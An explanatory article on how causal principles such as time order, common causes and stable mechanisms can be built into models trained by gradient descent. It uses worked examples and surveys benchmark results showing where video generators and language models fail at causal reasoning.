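# Building causality and other basic principles into models trained by gradient descent

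## What does it mean to build causality into a trained model?

Building causality into a model means fixing a rule about causes and effects, such as that a cause comes before its effect, regardless of what the model learns from its examples. Engineers make most current AI systems by choosing a general formula with many adjustable numbers, rather than by writing down the system's behaviour. A procedure called gradient descent then changes those numbers until the formula's outputs match a large set of examples. How the finished model handles cause and effect depends on the examples and the shape of the formula, and these may not produce a rule that people find too obvious to mention.

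### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters. Consider a model with one parameter, w, that predicts how many minutes a bus trip lasts by multiplying w by the trip's length in kilometres. Suppose the only record is a trip of 4 km that took 8 minutes, and training starts from w = 1, so the model predicts 4 minutes. A loss function expresses the mismatch as a number. With the squared error, a common choice, the loss is (4 − 8)² = 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes, here 2 × 4 × (4 − 8) = −32. The minus sign means that a larger w would lower the loss, so gradient descent raises w by 32 times a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, w becomes 1.32, the prediction becomes 5.28 minutes and the loss falls to about 7.4. Further steps bring w closer to 2, where the loss is zero. Large language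 models are trained in the same way, but with billions of parameters and a loss that is high when the model gave little probability to the word that came next.

A second record is of a 10 km trip that took 26 minutes. No single w fits both trips, and the best compromise is about 2.5. If an engineer adds a second parameter, so that the prediction is a + b × d, the model fits both trips perfectly with a = −4 and b = 3. For a trip of 1 km, which neither record covers, the one-parameter model predicts about 2.5 minutes, while the two-parameter model predicts minus one minute. Both models come from the same data and the same procedure, so their predictions differ only because of the design of the formula.

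Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, give the general reason. An engineer would like a low expected error on new cases, but nobody can compute that quantity, because it depends on the unknown distribution from which the cases come. Training minimises the average loss on the m examples at hand instead:

R_emp[f] = (1/m) Σ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where f is the model and c the loss. If the engineer allows too wide a class of formulas, a low average on the examples is poor evidence of a low error elsewhere. Leibniz, they recall, had already seen the difficulty: some equation passes through any scatter of ink spots shaken from a pen, so the existence of an equation proves nothing. Some restriction or ranking of the formulas has to come from outside the data.

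Even a good restriction helps only while new cases resemble the training cases. Theorems about learning usually assume that both are drawn independently from the same distribution. When the distribution changes, which is called a distribution shift, the theorems no longer apply. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of an image system that recognises cows with high accuracy but may miss a cow on a beach, because its training photographs rarely showed cows on beaches. Much of the interest in causal principles comes from the hope that causal relationships will still hold under shifts that break coincidental ones.

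### Priors, biases and constraints

An inductive bias is anything in a model's design or training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) traces the idea to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who proved in 1980 that a learning algorithm without inductive bias can do no better than memorise its examples. Choosing w × d for the bus is an inductive bias because it assumes that a trip of zero length takes no time.

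A prior is what a model or reasoner assumes before seeing the data. In Bayesian statistics, it is a probability for each hypothesis, which Bayes' rule multiplies by the probability of the data under that hypothesis. A passenger new to the bus line might put most of her prior on speeds of two to four minutes per kilometre and a little on everything else. A week of slow trips would change her mind, but if she had given zero probability to anything slower than four minutes, no number of trips would, because zero times anything is zero. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) similarly describes inductive bias as assumptions about the unknown function made before any observation, and adds that whether an assumption helps or hurts depends on what is true.

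There is a formula for what a prior buys. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, the n examples are independent, and training ends with a hypothesis h whose prior probability was P(h). Then, as Wilson shows in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ average loss on the examples + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

With a thousand examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.04 if h had a prior probability of one half, and about 0.19 if its prior probability was 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The inequality holds even if the prior is badly wrong, but it is then too loose to be useful. It applies only to new cases from the same source as the examples.

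A constraint is a more specific demand, such as that no bus trip lasts less than zero minutes. A soft constraint penalises violations during training and leaves them possible. The usual method, which von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues describe in their survey *Informed Machine Learning* (2019), adds a term to the loss:

total loss = λ₁ × (error on the examples) + λ₂ × (violation of the rule),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the engineer chooses. (The survey's version has a third term, a general penalty on complicated solutions.) For the bus, the violation could be the square of any negative prediction. On the two recorded trips this penalty is zero, because the model a + b × d predicts 8 and 26 minutes there, and so training still ends with minus one minute at 1 km. The penalty needs no record of an actual trip, though, so the engineer can also evaluate it at 1 km. Training then trades the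 rule against the records, and for any finite weight the best trade leaves the prediction slightly below zero.

A hard constraint holds for every input and every setting of the parameters. If the engineer writes the prediction as e^(a + b × d), it is positive whatever a and b are, so gradient descent can change them freely. This model also fits both records exactly, and it predicts 4.4 minutes for 1 km. Classifiers commonly use a similar function, softmax, which turns arbitrary scores into positive numbers that sum to one. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) uses softmax so that the network's outputs are always valid probabilities while its parameters remain unconstrained. But the exponential also imposes a curved shape that the rule of positive predictions doesn't require. For a trip of 20 km it predicts about 185 minutes, where the straight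 line gave 56.

Wilson thinks hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. He would rather allow a very flexible class of solutions and give the model a preference among them. In experiments he cites, a soft preference for rotational symmetry did as well as a network with the symmetry built in when tested on molecules, whose properties don't change when they are rotated. It did considerably better on data that were only roughly symmetric. He also notes that a constraint built into a network's design may not hold in practice. Convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, are designed so that shifting the picture shifts the response, but sampling errors inside the network disrupt this, and some trained networks without the design come closer to achieving it. For language, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) compares the biases of large networks to soft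 Bayesian priors and argues that these matter more than the outer limits of what such a network can represent. All of this concerns how well a model does over many cases, and even a strong preference does not guarantee that a rule will hold in every case.

### Six principles under one name

"Causality" can refer to several different claims. In the formulas below, an arrow means "causes", t is the time of an event, and p is a probability.

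1. Every event has a cause. For every event e there is an event c such that c → e.
2. Causes come before their effects. If c → e, then t(c) < t(e).
3. Influence travels at a limited speed. If c → e, then distance(c, e) ≤ v × (t(e) − t(c)) for some fixed speed v, which in relativity is the speed of light.
4. There are no causal loops. No chain of arrows X → Y → … → X leads from a variable back to itself.
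5. Correlated variables owe their correlation to causation or a common cause. If p(x, y) ≠ p(x) p(y), then X → Y, or Y → X, or there is a Z that causes both and for which p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) p(y | z).
6. Mechanisms stay the same when something else changes. Setting one variable from outside leaves p(xᵢ | direct causes of Xᵢ) as it was for every other variable Xᵢ.

Philosophers and physicists dispute several of these principles. The principles fall into two groups. Time order and limited speed concern time and space. To apply them, an engineer needs a date for each piece of data, and for the speed limit also a place, but doesn't need to know what causes what. The ban on loops, the common-cause principle and the stability of mechanisms concern a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. To apply these, someone must first decide what the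 variables are, which is easy for a table of medical measurements and hard for the pixels of a photograph or the words of a novel. The two groups therefore call for different methods. An engineer can apply a rule about dates just by limiting which inputs a formula uses, but needs a causal graph before applying a rule about one.

A causal graph doesn't have to include time. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen point out that most causal models leave it out, and give the example of altitude and temperature. Higher altitude causes lower temperature, and one can reason about this from a table of weather stations without dates. But if every arrow in a graph runs from an earlier event to a later one, the graph can't contain loops, because no chain of arrows can return to its start. Apparent loops, such as prices that affect demand and demand that affects prices, usually disappear once each variable is dated.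 Today's price affects tomorrow's demand, which affects the price of the day after.

In a causal graph with finitely many variables, "every event has a cause" and "there are no causal loops" cannot both be true. If there are no loops, following the arrows backwards always ends at a variable with no arrow pointing at it, and so with no cause in the graph. Modellers avoid this conflict by leaving the causes of such variables outside the graph. Universal causation is therefore more a claim about the world than a condition that an engineer could impose on a model's output.

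The common-cause principle comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose book on the direction of time was published in 1956, after his death. It lets us infer from a correlation that some causal connection exists, but not which one. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen stress that with two variables and no background knowledge, X → Y, Y → X and a hidden common cause can all produce exactly the same data, so a larger sample does not help to choose between them.

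Weather stations also illustrate the stability of mechanisms. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but temperature should depend on altitude in much the same way in both, since the physics is the same. A model that splits the Austrian data into p(altitude) × p(temperature | altitude) can therefore reuse the second factor in Switzerland. A model that splits the data into p(temperature) × p(altitude | temperature) fits Austria just as well but has to relearn both factors in Switzerland.

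### Seeing, doing and imagining

A structural causal model adds to a causal graph an equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value from its direct causes and from chance:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes of Xᵢ, Uᵢ),

where Uᵢ stands for everything that the model leaves out. The sign := marks an assignment, which works in one direction only. Altitude fixes temperature, and heating a valley does not raise it.

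In one of Reichenbach's own examples, the leading lady and leading man of a small touring theatre company sometimes fall ill on the same night because they eat at the same restaurants and the food is sometimes bad. The graph has three variables, tainted food (T), the lady's illness (L) and the man's illness (M), with arrows T → L and T → M and no arrow between L and M. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is bad and 0.1 if it is good. Each actor is therefore ill on 17% of nights, and both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if the illnesses were independent.

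Suppose one learns that the lady is ill. This is evidence about the food, whose probability of being bad rises from 0.10 to 0.47, and so the probability that the man is ill rises too:

p(M | L) = 0.47 × 0.8 + 0.53 × 0.1 ≈ 0.43.

Suppose instead that she falls ill because of something from outside, say a virus she caught from a neighbour, and that it does not spread to him. This is an intervention, written do(L = 1), where 1 stands for "ill". It replaces the equation for L by a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* makes clear, no human action need be involved; any suitably independent process will do. Her illness now carries no information about the food, which keeps its original probabilities:

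p(M | do(L = 1)) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17.

A model trained by gradient descent on records of ordinary nights to predict the man's illness from the lady's settles at 0.43, because that answer minimises its loss. The answer is right for ordinary nights, but on the night of the virus it is too high by a factor of two and a half. Training on more records of ordinary nights won't correct this error, because it only brings the model's prediction closer to 0.43.

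A counterfactual is a question about a particular case that has already happened. One night the food was bad and the lady fell ill. Would she have been ill had the food been good? Schölkopf and von Kügelgen calculate the answer in three steps: use what happened to update the probabilities of the chance terms, change the equation that the question is about, and compute the result. Suppose the equation for the lady's illness contains a random number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and she falls ill if U is below 0.8 with bad food or below 0.1 with good food. Since she fell ill with bad food, U was below 0.8. She would have fallen ill with good food only if U was also below 0.1, which now has a probability of 0.1/0.8, or one in eight. Without knowing what happened that night, the probability of illness with good food would be one in ten.

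The answer of one in eight depends on the equation, and no record of nights can confirm it. If independent chances decide how she reacts to bad food and to good food, every probability in the example stays the same but the answer becomes one in ten. Other equations with the same probabilities give any value from zero to one in eight. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen acknowledge that some statisticians are suspicious of counterfactuals because nobody can observe one. When building a model, a fixed graph can be enough to answer some questions about interventions, but questions about what would have happened may also require fixed equations.

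### Structure, training data or a separate checker

An engineer can try to make a model of the theatre company follow its graph in three ways. The first is to build the graph into the model's structure by leaving out any path through which a change to L could alter the prediction for M. The second is to add training examples of nights when the lady fell ill for reasons unrelated to food, labelled as such. The third is to write a separate program that checks the trained model's answers and rejects any in which the lady's virus makes the man more likely to be ill.

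Von Rueden and colleagues count the loss as another place to build in a principle. But like added data, a penalty in the loss affects the model only through training, which may end before the model fully satisfies the principle. The semantic loss, a penalty for breaking logical rules, appears in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026). It equals minus the logarithm of the total probability that the model gives to outputs that satisfy the rule. A model that puts 99% of its probability on permitted outputs has a penalty of only about 0.01, so training puts little pressure on it to remove the last 1%.

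*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) illustrates the alternative with a house alarm that goes off if there is a burglary or an earthquake. One network predicts burglary, earthquake and alarm separately and is penalized when the three predictions disagree. Another predicts only burglary and earthquake, and a program applies the rule to compute the alarm from them, so the three cannot disagree.

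Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, rank such choices by the assurance they give. Networks trained without any stated requirement, which need outside checking, are at one end, and networks whose architecture contains the requirement are at the other. A checker can be as strict as needed about a model's answers, but it leaves the model unchanged and can test only what someone has stated formally. Chiatti and colleagues also warn that in models with built-in physics, the assurance depends on the assumed structure being correct. If the leading lady's virus is contagious, a model with no path from L to M will still predict that it makes no difference to the leading man, however much data the model is given.

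## Where do trained models break causal principles?

The model of the theatre company goes wrong on the night of the virus because its records cover only ordinary nights. Errors in large models that learn from videos, text or simulations are harder to explain. The model may never have learned the principle it breaks, or it may have learned a rule of thumb that works only in familiar cases. It may also follow the principle, and the apparent error may come from something else in the test, such as a flickering background or odd wording. The explanation matters because building in a principle would not fix a faulty test.

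Much of the recent evidence comes from video generators. Engineers hope to use them as "world models" that predict the results of a robot's or self-driving car's actions. For this use, the videos must show the correct results as well as look convincing.

### Videos played backwards

One way to test whether a model has learned that causes come before effects is to play a video backwards. *YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models, whose parameters anyone can download, in this way. It used 1,232 real clips of three to five seconds: 500 of everyday events, 400 of human actions, 200 of animals and 132 of physics experiments.

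All 13 are diffusion models, which generate a video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. During training, a program adds noise to a real video and the network estimates that noise. The denoising loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. It tends to be lower for videos that resemble the training data, and it sets an approximate upper limit on −log p(video), where p is the model's probability for the video. Xie and colleagues therefore treat a higher loss as a sign that the model gives a video a lower probability. They added the same noise to the forward and reversed versions of each clip, at ten stages of the denoising process, and compared the average losses.

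Their first measure, the Reverse Surprise Index (RSI), is the share of clips on which the reversed version has the higher loss:

RSI = (clips with loss(reversed) > loss(forward)) / (all clips),

averaged over the four groups of clips. A model whose loss had nothing to do with the direction of time would score about 50%.

A high score need not involve causation. If someone reverses a film of a car cruising along a motorway, the car drives backwards. That is rare in films, and a model can pick up the rarity without representing any cause. If someone reverses a film of a hammer smashing a vase, the shards also assemble themselves before the hammer arrives. In an experiment with infants by the psychologists Leslie and Keeble, which Xie and colleagues take as their pattern, reversing a causal event produced more surprise than reversing a non-causal one. The Causality Cognition Index (CCI) looks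 for the same difference in a model:

CCI = RSI(clips with a visible cause and effect) − RSI(other clips).

Another AI model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, sorted the clips into the two groups. On 60 clear cases it largely agreed with people, and the two groups contained almost the same amount of motion. The table gives the results for people and five of the models. The numbers in the models' names are their parameter counts in billions.

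| | RSI, all clips | RSI, visible cause and effect | RSI, other clips | CCI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 79.1% | 85.1% | 76.4% | 8.7 |
| LTX-Video-2B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 58.2% | −0.2 |
| Wan2.2-A14B | 54.2% | 55.7% | 50.2% | 5.5 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 53.2% | 54.8% | 48.9% | 5.9 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 45.5% | 46.9% | 41.6% | 5.4 |
| AnimateDiff-SDXL | 41.2% | 38.9% | 44.0% | −5.1 |

The annotators scored 20 points higher than the best model, even though they answered "unknown" for about a fifth of the clips and each such answer counted as half right. That model, LTX-Video-2B, is the most sensitive to the direction of time but does not distinguish clips with a visible cause from clips without one, so a model can have the first kind of sensitivity without the second.

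The CCI makes some models look better than they are. Wan2.1-1.3B reaches 5.4 points, well over half the human figure, but it scores below 50% on both groups of clips. Xie and colleagues warn that a high CCI is unreliable when the RSI is low, and they credit no model with more than a preliminary grasp of causation.

On the 500 everyday clips, 11 of the 13 models favoured the reversed version, and none of the 11 scored above 38%. Guessing would nearly always give a score between 45% and 55% on that many clips, so the loss of these models does depend on the direction of play, but in the wrong sense. Xie and colleagues suggest that such models capture how smoothly a picture changes from frame to frame without having learned a direction of time. The two exceptions, both LTX models, compress each frame far more heavily than the others do, so the way a model encodes video may matter too. HunyuanVideo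 scored 25.8% on the everyday clips but 86.5% on human actions, above the annotators' 76.0%. The RSI evidently measures something besides time order, and a single average conceals this.

Still, human judgments give some reason to trust the ranking of the models. Forty people compared videos from the 13 models and chose the ones with more plausible causes and effects. Their ranking agreed fairly well with the one Xie and colleagues obtained by combining the two indices (Kendall's τ = 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). The combined ranking also correlates with parameter count (τ = 0.66) and, less strongly, with release date (τ = 0.46). But the models come from several developers and differ in much besides size. Within the LTX family, the model with 2 billion parameters beats the one with 13 billion on both indices.

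Xie and colleagues could not test closed commercial systems because computing the loss requires access to a model's parameters. The method also fails for events that look the same forwards and backwards, such as a swinging Newton's cradle. It does not test interventions either. A model could give low probability to every vase that reassembles itself and still fail to predict what would happen if someone replaced the hammer with a feather.

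### Changing one thing and comparing

Other tests do change the hammer. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalCascade, a test with 50 scenes built in Blender, a 3D graphics program that can also simulate motion. Each scene contains a chain of events, such as a collision that sets one object moving so that it strikes another. Li and colleagues gave nine open models the first frame and a short text, had them generate the rest, and compared the results with the simulation.

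Li and colleagues measured overlap, which is the area where both videos show motion divided by the area where at least one does. The average overlap was 0.194 when timing didn't matter and 0.043 when motion also had to happen at the right moment. The best model, Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, reached 0.312 and 0.080. Some of this drop is automatic because the second criterion is stricter. To find out how much came from videos that were merely late or slow, they shifted and stretched the generated videos in time to get the best match. The average rose only from 0.043 to 0.063, so timing explains only a little of the mismatch, and most of it lies in what moves and how.

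The texts came in three versions. One described only the scene, another added the event that starts the chain, and the last spelled out the main events of the whole chain. Li and colleagues also had an automatic evaluator answer questions about whether the right events occurred, in the right order and for the right reason. With the full chain in the text, the average score on these questions rose from 0.193 to 0.325, but the overlap with correct timing rose only from 0.043 to 0.067. Spelling out the events helped the models with what should happen, but they still could not show it happening properly.

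When a video model generates an event correctly, this is good evidence that it has learned the dynamics only if the prompt doesn't mention the event. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, give the example of a falling apple. The model may have learned how unsupported objects behave, or it may simply be following a prompt that mentions a fall.

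To test interventions, Li and colleagues prepared 2,832 variants of their scenes by deleting, moving or resizing an object or changing its mass, and used 225 of them to test the models. Each change should affect whatever depends on it and leave the rest of the motion as it was. One score measures whether motion appears or disappears as it does in the simulator, and the other measures whether unaffected motion stays the same. All nine models were weak on the required changes, and the best scores for leaving other motion alone were only about 0.25 to 0.30. Some pairs of videos were nearly identical although the intervention should have had large effects, while others differed in the wrong way.

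It would be natural to conclude that the models have learned nothing about causal chains. An audit of 90 generated videos makes that less certain. In 84.4% of them, the earliest error was that the scene itself did not hold together or that an expected event did not occur. Only in 15.6% did the first error concern the path from cause to effect, the order of events or the outcome. If a domino melts before anything touches it, the video can't show whether the model knows what a falling domino does. (A collision that never takes place is more ambiguous, since it may be a causal failure in its own right.)

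Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026) point out in *CRONOS* that a generated video can be physically correct and still differ from a single simulated reference, because the first frame usually doesn't show how fast an object is moving or how heavy it is. They therefore simulated each event with three sets of physical values and compared each generated video with the closest of the three. In these simple events, an object rolls off an edge, hits another object, or passes behind one and reappears. They then changed the camera angle, the surroundings, the object or its colour.

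The quality of every model's videos varied substantially with the camera angle, and changing the colour did less harm. Both changes alter how an event looks but not what causes it, so a model that had learned how objects fall should produce about equally good videos from every angle. The results are fairly direct evidence that the models' knowledge works in familiar cases but does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

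The most successful model in the same test, MiniMax-H3, generated an acceptable video in 36% of cases. To count as acceptable, a video had to be physically plausible and also keep its background still and the shape and look of its objects constant. Another AI model gave MiniMax-H3 0.91 out of 1 for physical plausibility alone. Cosmos3-Super scored about the same, but succeeded in only 19% of cases when it started from one frame and 30% when it started from five. It often failed because an object's appearance changed during the video. For these two models, the low success rates seem to have more to do with unstable pictures than with wrong physics.

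Begiristain and colleagues tested two sizes of one model, Cosmos2.5. Given five frames, the version with 2 billion parameters succeeded in 23% of cases and the version with 14 billion in 14%. This result runs against the correlation with model size in *YoCausal*. It comes from only one pair, but comparing two versions of one model isolates the effect of size better than comparing models from different developers.

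All these results concern open models, but *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) included five closed ones. It used still frames from recordings of street traffic and robot arms, with 319 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair differed in one physical condition. In one pair, a van drives alongside the camera car at the same speed, and the camera car then either accelerates hard or brakes hard. Neither prompt mentions which vehicle ends up ahead. The AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether the two actions differed as they should, whether the motions diverged in a physically sensible way, whether the background stayed the same, and whether the outcomes differed in the right direction.

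The best model, Grok Imagine, passed 51.7% of these checks, just ahead of Google's Veo 3.1 with 50.9%. The closed models averaged 43.1% and the open ones 27.8%. These scores include a check on the background, which is relatively easy and has little to do with causation. Grok Imagine passed 45.1% of the checks on outcomes. The leading commercial systems therefore share the open models' weakness, though in a milder form.

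Success depended strongly on what changed. Averaged over the models, the outcomes differed correctly in 40.4% of the pairs that varied the force or extent of an action, 14.2% of those that varied the friction of a surface, and 7.4% of those that varied the mass of an object. Cai and colleagues note that friction is arguably no harder to simulate than force. They think the models do better when the change is visible. A hard start looks different from a gentle one, and training videos contain plenty of both, while a light cup and a heavy block can look identical in the first frame. If they are right, the models have learned what certain actions look like, and the hidden quantity that decides the outcome has little effect on what they generate.

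Cai and colleagues stress pairs in which each video looks right by itself and only the comparison reveals the fault. HunyuanVideo-1.5, for example, passed the physics check in 64.4% of single videos but 12.2% of pairs. Such hidden faults would be dangerous in planning, because a car's software would receive two convincing predictions with no sign that the model had failed to account for the difference between them. But they are a minority of the failures. Among 314 cases in which both videos passed every separate check, the motions failed the comparison in 13.1% and the outcomes in 8.3%. When a pair failed, at least one of its videos had usually failed a separate check already. Often the model had not carried out the action in the prompt, and a video in which the car never brakes can't be used to test how friction affects its stopping distance. Even Grok Imagine carried out the action in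 only 69.2% of single videos.

### Physical laws on video

In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure quantities that a physical law relates to each other, so they don't need a reference video for comparison. Their 40 tasks range from pendulums and mirrors to melting ice. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed v under gravity g reaches a height H = v²/4g and lands at a distance R = v²/g, so H/R is 0.25 for any speed and any strength of gravity. A program can track the ball, measure H and R in pixels, and calculate how far the ratio is from 0.25. A pendulum allows a similar test, because the period of small swings depends on the length of the string and not on the weight of the bob.

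Eight models generated four videos for each task, 1,280 in all. Each video received a consistency score C from an AI judge, for whether the necessary objects and events were visible throughout, and a physics score P from the measurements, both out of 100. The total was

S = 0.15 × C + 0.85 × P if C was at least 80, and S = 0.15 × C otherwise.

ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first with an average of 57.76, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.89. CogVideoX1.5-5B came last with 18.81. To check the measurements, Gao and colleagues also applied them to 480 simple animations they had made to obey the laws. These scored 97.5 on physics, so the program can recognise correct motion when it is clearly visible.

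The formula still mixes consistency with physics. A video with flawless physics and a consistency score of 79 gets less than 12 points. On the hardest tasks, only 56.9% of the videos reached the consistency threshold, so many low totals there come from objects that vanish or events that never take place. Free fall is a clearer case because every video of a falling ball passed the consistency check, yet the average total was 26.61. Consistency contributed between 12 and 15 of those points, so the physics score must have been about 14 to 17 out of 100. The ball stays whole and falls, but the distance doesn't grow with the square of the time. The simplest explanation here is that the models never learned this law in training.

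At the other extreme, all eight models scored between 93 and 99 on connected vessels, where the liquid should stand at the same height in each. But the melting tasks suggest that a model can score high without understanding the physics. When floating ice melts, the water level stays the same, and Seedance scored 95.61 on this task. When the ice contains a stone, the level should fall, because the stone displaces less water on the bottom than it did while the ice held it up. Every model, including Seedance, scored zero for physics on that task. A model that never changed the water level would do well on plain ice and badly on ice with a stone.

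These tasks test physical laws, and a video can break a physical law without breaking a more general causal principle. For example, a ball that falls at the wrong rate still falls after someone lets go of it, so the cause still precedes the effect. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether models respect time order. They mainly test whether models keep mechanisms stable, since the law of falling should be the same in every scene.

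AI judges are a weak point in all of this work. Gao and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 64.6% of questions about the physics of videos, compared with 88.4% of questions about the objects in them. People are also an imperfect standard. Two annotators who ranked the same pairs of videos for physical correctness agreed on 56.6% of them, and the measurement program agreed with an annotator on 51.6%. In *What-If World*, the AI judge agreed with human labels 82.3% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other. So a difference of a few points between two models on any of these tests means little.

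### Causal questions in words

A language model can answer questions about causes directly, and two early tests of this became standard. Jin and colleagues introduced one of them, CLadder, in 2023, with about 10,000 questions across the three levels of seeing, doing and imagining. A question in its style might give the probabilities for the theatre company and ask whether the lady's virus makes the leading man more likely to be ill. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a program starts from a causal graph with yes-or-no variables, calculates the answer, and uses a template to turn the graph and question into English. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) lists ten types of question, including questions about the average effect of a treatment and about collider bias, the false correlation that appears between two causes when one looks only at cases that share their effect.

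Corr2Cause tests the opposite inference, from correlations to causes. A typical item describes a closed system of three variables, where A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. The model must decide whether A causes C. A and B would correlate if C caused both, or if influence ran along a chain through C in either direction. The only remaining graph is A → C ← B, so A does cause C. The number of possible graphs grows quickly with more variables, and because the variables are only letters, a model can't guess the answer from their everyday meaning.

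Early language models did badly on both tests, perhaps partly because texts tend to mention a cause before its effect. A model that learns "X comes before Y in the sentence" can then fit most of the training data as well as one that learns "X causes Y". *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) tested this by training language models further on texts about invented relations between events. The models inferred that one event caused another only if the two appeared in the same order during training and in the test. In these experiments the models had learned only the relative position of two names, so they had failed to learn the causal relation rather than failed to apply it.

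A 2025 follow-up that used ordinary wording, *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, compares models' answers to "Does E cause F?" and "Is F caused by E?", which mean the same thing. The two answers agreed markedly less often when the researchers reversed a true causal relation, so that the right answer was no, than when they left it as it was. A model that reasoned from the relation itself would give the same answer to both wordings.

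Scores on Corr2Cause had already risen by then. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true relations it finds. Two models that work through a problem at length before answering, OpenAI's o3-mini and the full version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 66.28 and 64.57. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with about a tenth of the parameters scored 48.56. When the researchers divided the task into four stages and prompted the models through them, with no further training, the scores rose to 83.83 for o3-mini and 79.83 for DeepSeek-R1. A change of prompt can't teach a model much about causal graphs, so a good part of the original failure must have come from models not applying abilities they already had.

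There seem to be no published scores on Corr2Cause or CLadder for the leading models of 2026. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes frontier models as making systematic errors on CLadder's questions about interventions and counterfactuals, but it appears to be summarising the original 2023 results. The closest recent evidence comes from *CausalDS* (2026), which tests language models as data analysts. OpenAI's GPT-6 has a pass rate of 96.1% in one of the test's rankings and 90.4% in another, compared with 81.0% and 69.0% for the older GPT-5.5. These scores cast doubt on whether textbook questions about causes are still hard for the best models, but they don't settle it, because analysing a data set and deducing a graph from a list of correlations are different tasks.

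Even a high score on CLadder would demonstrate only part of the causal reasoning a model needs. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes that each question supplies the causal graph and all the numbers, which leaves only the calculation to the model. A doctor who asks a chatbot whether a drug works supplies neither, and the model must first notice that the patients who took the drug may have differed from those who did not. A model could score perfectly on the test without ever noticing this. It could also do so while occasionally relying on word order, since questions built from a fixed template might never expose the problem.

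### Orbits without gravity

In videos and texts, it is hard to say exactly what a model should have learned. The motion of planets is simpler, because Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learned to predict the paths of planets. Its predictions were accurate. The researchers then asked whether it had also found the law that produces those paths.

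The researchers used what they call an inductive bias probe. A model that has learned a law should need only a few examples of a new task that depends on it, and should extend them to other cases as the law requires. Here the new task was to predict the force on a planet. The researchers then searched for the formula that best described the model's answers to new cases. A model with a bias towards Newtonian mechanics would have produced something close to m₁m₂/r², but the search returned a formula that made no physical sense.

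A model can predict orbits accurately without learning the law of gravity. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a model can likewise learn regularities in the shapes and speeds of orbits. But if the Sun had twice its mass, its force on the Earth at a given distance would double, and an orbit of the Earth's present size would take 365/√2 days, or about 258. A model that has learned only how long orbits of each size take in our solar system would still predict 365. The pattern it has learned holds as long as the mechanism behind it stays the same, and the model can't predict the effects of intervening on that mechanism.

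Training on more data did not fix the problem. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a transformer about the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, did not represent gravitational forces internally even after training on 20 billion tokens (the units into which the data are divided). The paper describes the reason as unclear and sets out to investigate it. The model is tiny by present standards, so the result does not show that a frontier model would fail in the same way.

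The orbital model did not use the law of force on the one task that required it. The model may still represent the force in a form that a few examples of the new task cannot bring out, in which case the probe would miss it. But models that did better on such probes also did better when trained on further tasks that depend on the underlying mechanics.

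## How can a constraint hold whatever gradient descent does?

The exponential in the bus example kept every predicted time positive whatever values training gave to a and b. Most rules are harder to build into a formula, so engineers also use methods that have weaker guarantees but suit more kinds of rule. To compare these methods, suppose a network outputs the probability that the theatre company will perform tonight and the probability that it will cancel. The two must sum to 1, but after training on the examples alone, the network gives (0.7, 0.5), which sums to 1.2. Nothing in the network connects the two outputs, and the company may have kept separate, incomplete records of performances and cancellations.

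### A penalty in the loss

The simplest method is the penalty from the first section. Let the outputs be y₁ and y₂, and let L be the weight of the penalty:

total loss = (y₁ − 0.7)² + (y₂ − 0.5)² + L × (y₁ + y₂ − 1)².

The best compromise lowers both numbers by the same amount d, which makes the total 2d² + L(0.2 − 2d)². This is smallest when d = 0.2L/(1 + 2L), and the remaining violation is

y₁ + y₂ − 1 = 0.2/(1 + 2L).

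The violation is 0.067 with L = 1 and about 0.001 with L = 100. As in the bus example, no finite weight brings the violation to zero, because the squared penalty is almost flat near the permitted sum, while the error on the examples still grows at a steady rate as the sum approaches that value.

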